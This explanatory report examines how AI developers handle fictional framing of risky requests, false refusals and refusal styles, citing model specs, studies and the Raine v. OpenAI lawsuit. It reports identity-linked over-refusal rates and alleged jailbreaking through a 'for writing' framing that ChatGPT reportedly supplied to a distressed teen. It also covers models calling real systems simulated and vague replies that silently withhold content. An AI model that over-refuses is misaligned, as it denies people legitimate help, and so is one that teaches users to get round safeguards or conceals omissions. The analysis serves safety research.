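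The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same, so a hypothetical framing still can't lift a hard rule. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that when a model takes actions, it should treat their side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. A rule like this would have applied to the hacking exercises that Anthropic investigated, where models kept describing real systems as simulated. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects rather than all effects. The exception for explicit instructions leaves some room for framing.

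The same review criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. With framing, for instance, an obvious example such as a pamphlet with a disclaimer gives little guidance on a realistic crime novel.

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour the company wants. The constitution is the final authority on Claude's intended character and plays a part in training, though some specialised models don't fully fit it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic counted refusing to engage with hypotheticals or fiction as excessive caution, and suggested that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. For the most dangerous tasks,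 that could mean declining even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

Some invented numbers show how this exercise treats framing. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of the 990 honest ones, and the other 10 would each use it to do 500 units of harm:

benefit − harm = 990 × 1 − 10 × 500 = −4,010

Refusing is better. If the model answered everyone who added "for a novel", the 10 could add it too, and the total would stay the same. Now suppose the model writes a scene without working details. It might be worth 0.8 units to each honest person and enable only 10 units of harm by each of the others:

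990 × 0.8 − 10 × 10 = 692

The scene is worth writing because its content is less dangerous, and the model can write it without identifying the novelists among the 1,000. A claim that is hard to fake could also change the result, because fewer dishonest people could make it.

These documents set out what the developers intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its specification.

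### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training applies a similar idea. It multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, and the grader looks mainly at what the reply contains. A story with dangerous instructions should score as badly as the instructions alone, but a story that leaves them out can earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than o3, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its replies were more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other respects, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers found similar results in controlled experiments, which makes the method a likelier cause.

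This approach should make cosmetic framings less useful, because the reply has to be safe however innocent the request looks. It depends on a grader that can recognise dangerous content in any form, including dialogue and verse. It works best when the content is dangerous no matter who reads it. A reply that is safe for most readers may harm someone in a crisis, so the model still has to consider who might be asking.

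### Fictional framing in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT sometimes directed him to crisis services but also told him it could discuss suicide for writing or world-building, and that he then gave this as his reason to get answers the model would otherwise have withheld.

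OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the model had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. These are the two sides' own accounts.

If the allegation is accurate, the user got the framing from the model. Anyone who reads a message naming an acceptable purpose learns what to say, whatever their real reason. The October 2025 ban on asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse would rule out at least some of these messages.

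In the same specification, OpenAI told models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that a user is at risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. By that standard, a model shouldn't ignore earlier signs of distress because the user presents a later request as fiction. A grieving person may really be writing a novel about grief, so a real manuscript doesn't show that its author is safe. The model can discuss the characters and the story, leave out anything dangerous, and pay attention to how the writer is doing.

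### False refusals

A model that is stricter about framing will also refuse more harmless requests, as happened when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model to refuse requests in the past tense. Some groups may be refused more than others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assigned 15 identities, such as "a Black person" or "a Christian", to 16 open models. They asked the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. These tasks are all legitimate, so the researchers counted every refusal as unwarranted.

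The table shows the percentage of requests that six of the models refused:

| Model | Sentence logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.6% | 35.7% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 7.7% | 13.2% |

False refusals almost disappeared in later Llama models but became more common in Gemma 2. Across all 16 models, false refusals averaged 14.7% on the offensiveness task. Without the two Llama 2 models, the average would be about 5%.

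The assigned identity strongly affected how often some models refused. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of offensiveness requests with an identity and almost none without one. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black identity, 12.3% for a white one, about 8% for Muslim and transgender identities, and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The high rate for white identities suggests that models reacted partly to any mention of race, not only to minority groups.

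These prompts gave the identity to the model, so they don't show how often it would refuse a user who belongs to one of the groups. Some replies may also have been reasonable objections to the role, such as saying that an AI has no personal opinions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think earlier research overestimated the effect of identity, because the choice of model and task mattered a lot and identity mattered less in more capable models.

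Refusals also varied across the nine paraphrases of each task. Models refused more often when they could answer freely than when the prompt restricted them to a label. A researcher who tested only one format could therefore have mistaken an effect of the format for an effect of identity. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study identified refusals by stock phrases, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

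### Which refusals users accept

Developers can also change how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each. Every request seemed neutral, but the researchers gave the participant a harmless or malicious motive for making it. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book or as someone looking for material to offend people.

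GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, partial compliance and full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive, and reacted worst to bare refusals. Partial compliance lowered their ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did, and the other two kinds fell in between.

Whether the reply matched participants' expectations explained far more of their ratings than their motive did. Motive still had some effect in combination with the type of reply, with malicious participants resenting refusals more than those with a harmless motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent, but acknowledge that detecting intent accurately would add substantial value. Ratings can't settle this question, because participants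 also preferred full compliance when they were pretending to want something harmful.

Partial compliance can mislead users. In this study, it meant giving a deliberately vague or incomplete reply without saying that anything was held back, so a user could take it for the best answer available. That seems to conflict with the honesty and transparency that OpenAI now names among its five values. A model could instead give the general information and say what it left out, but the study didn't test that combination.

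The researchers also tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on requests with and without a stated motive. The models often answered neutral requests when the stated motive was harmless and refused in some form when it was malicious. They couldn't check either claim, so a dishonest user would have done better to state a harmless motive. Partial compliance was rare, perhaps partly because reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. Safe-completion training rewards general but useful replies more highly, and the nine models didn't include GPT-5.

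The participants were role-playing, and each saw only single, prewritten replies. Real users who need an answer may react more strongly, particularly after several refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated refusals with 599 people, who each rated 18 replies. In that study, the model declined because it supposedly lacked reliable information, so the results may not apply to refusals on safety grounds.

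People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. People also rated the other answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that always answered. If safety refusals work the same way, a developer can't make up for a high rate of false refusals by explaining each one politely.

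### Filters and account checks

Developers can also rely less on the model's own refusals. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI argued that a model is badly placed to prevent some kinds of misuse, such as spam and scams, because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. The company handles these mainly at the level of the whole service, where it can, for example, block particular requests, monitor for unusual activity and act on reports.

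Such checks have advantages against framing. A filter that examines only the reply isn't influenced by the user's stated reason for wanting it. A check on the account can use evidence from many conversations. A user who has reworded one refused request 20 times looks different from a novelist who asks once, but a model with access to only the latest chat can't tell them apart. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the earlier version of most revised story prompts was in a different conversation, so evidence from across conversations could help a great deal.

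However, a filter has to recognise harmful content in the reply, and the judges that researchers use for the same job make many mistakes with fiction. Even a good filter raises many false alarms when harmful replies are rare. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flagged replies that are actually harmful is

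(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

If the service blocked every flagged reply, it would block about ten harmless replies for each harmful one. Many of the harmless ones would presumably be fiction, teaching material or research, since these resemble harmful content most closely.

Account checks often take effect only after the user has an answer. They also require the company to keep and analyse private conversations, and a banned user may be able to open another account. People who download an open-weight model can run it without any filter or account. For those models, the developer has to build any lasting protection into the model itself, so how the model responds to wording still matters.
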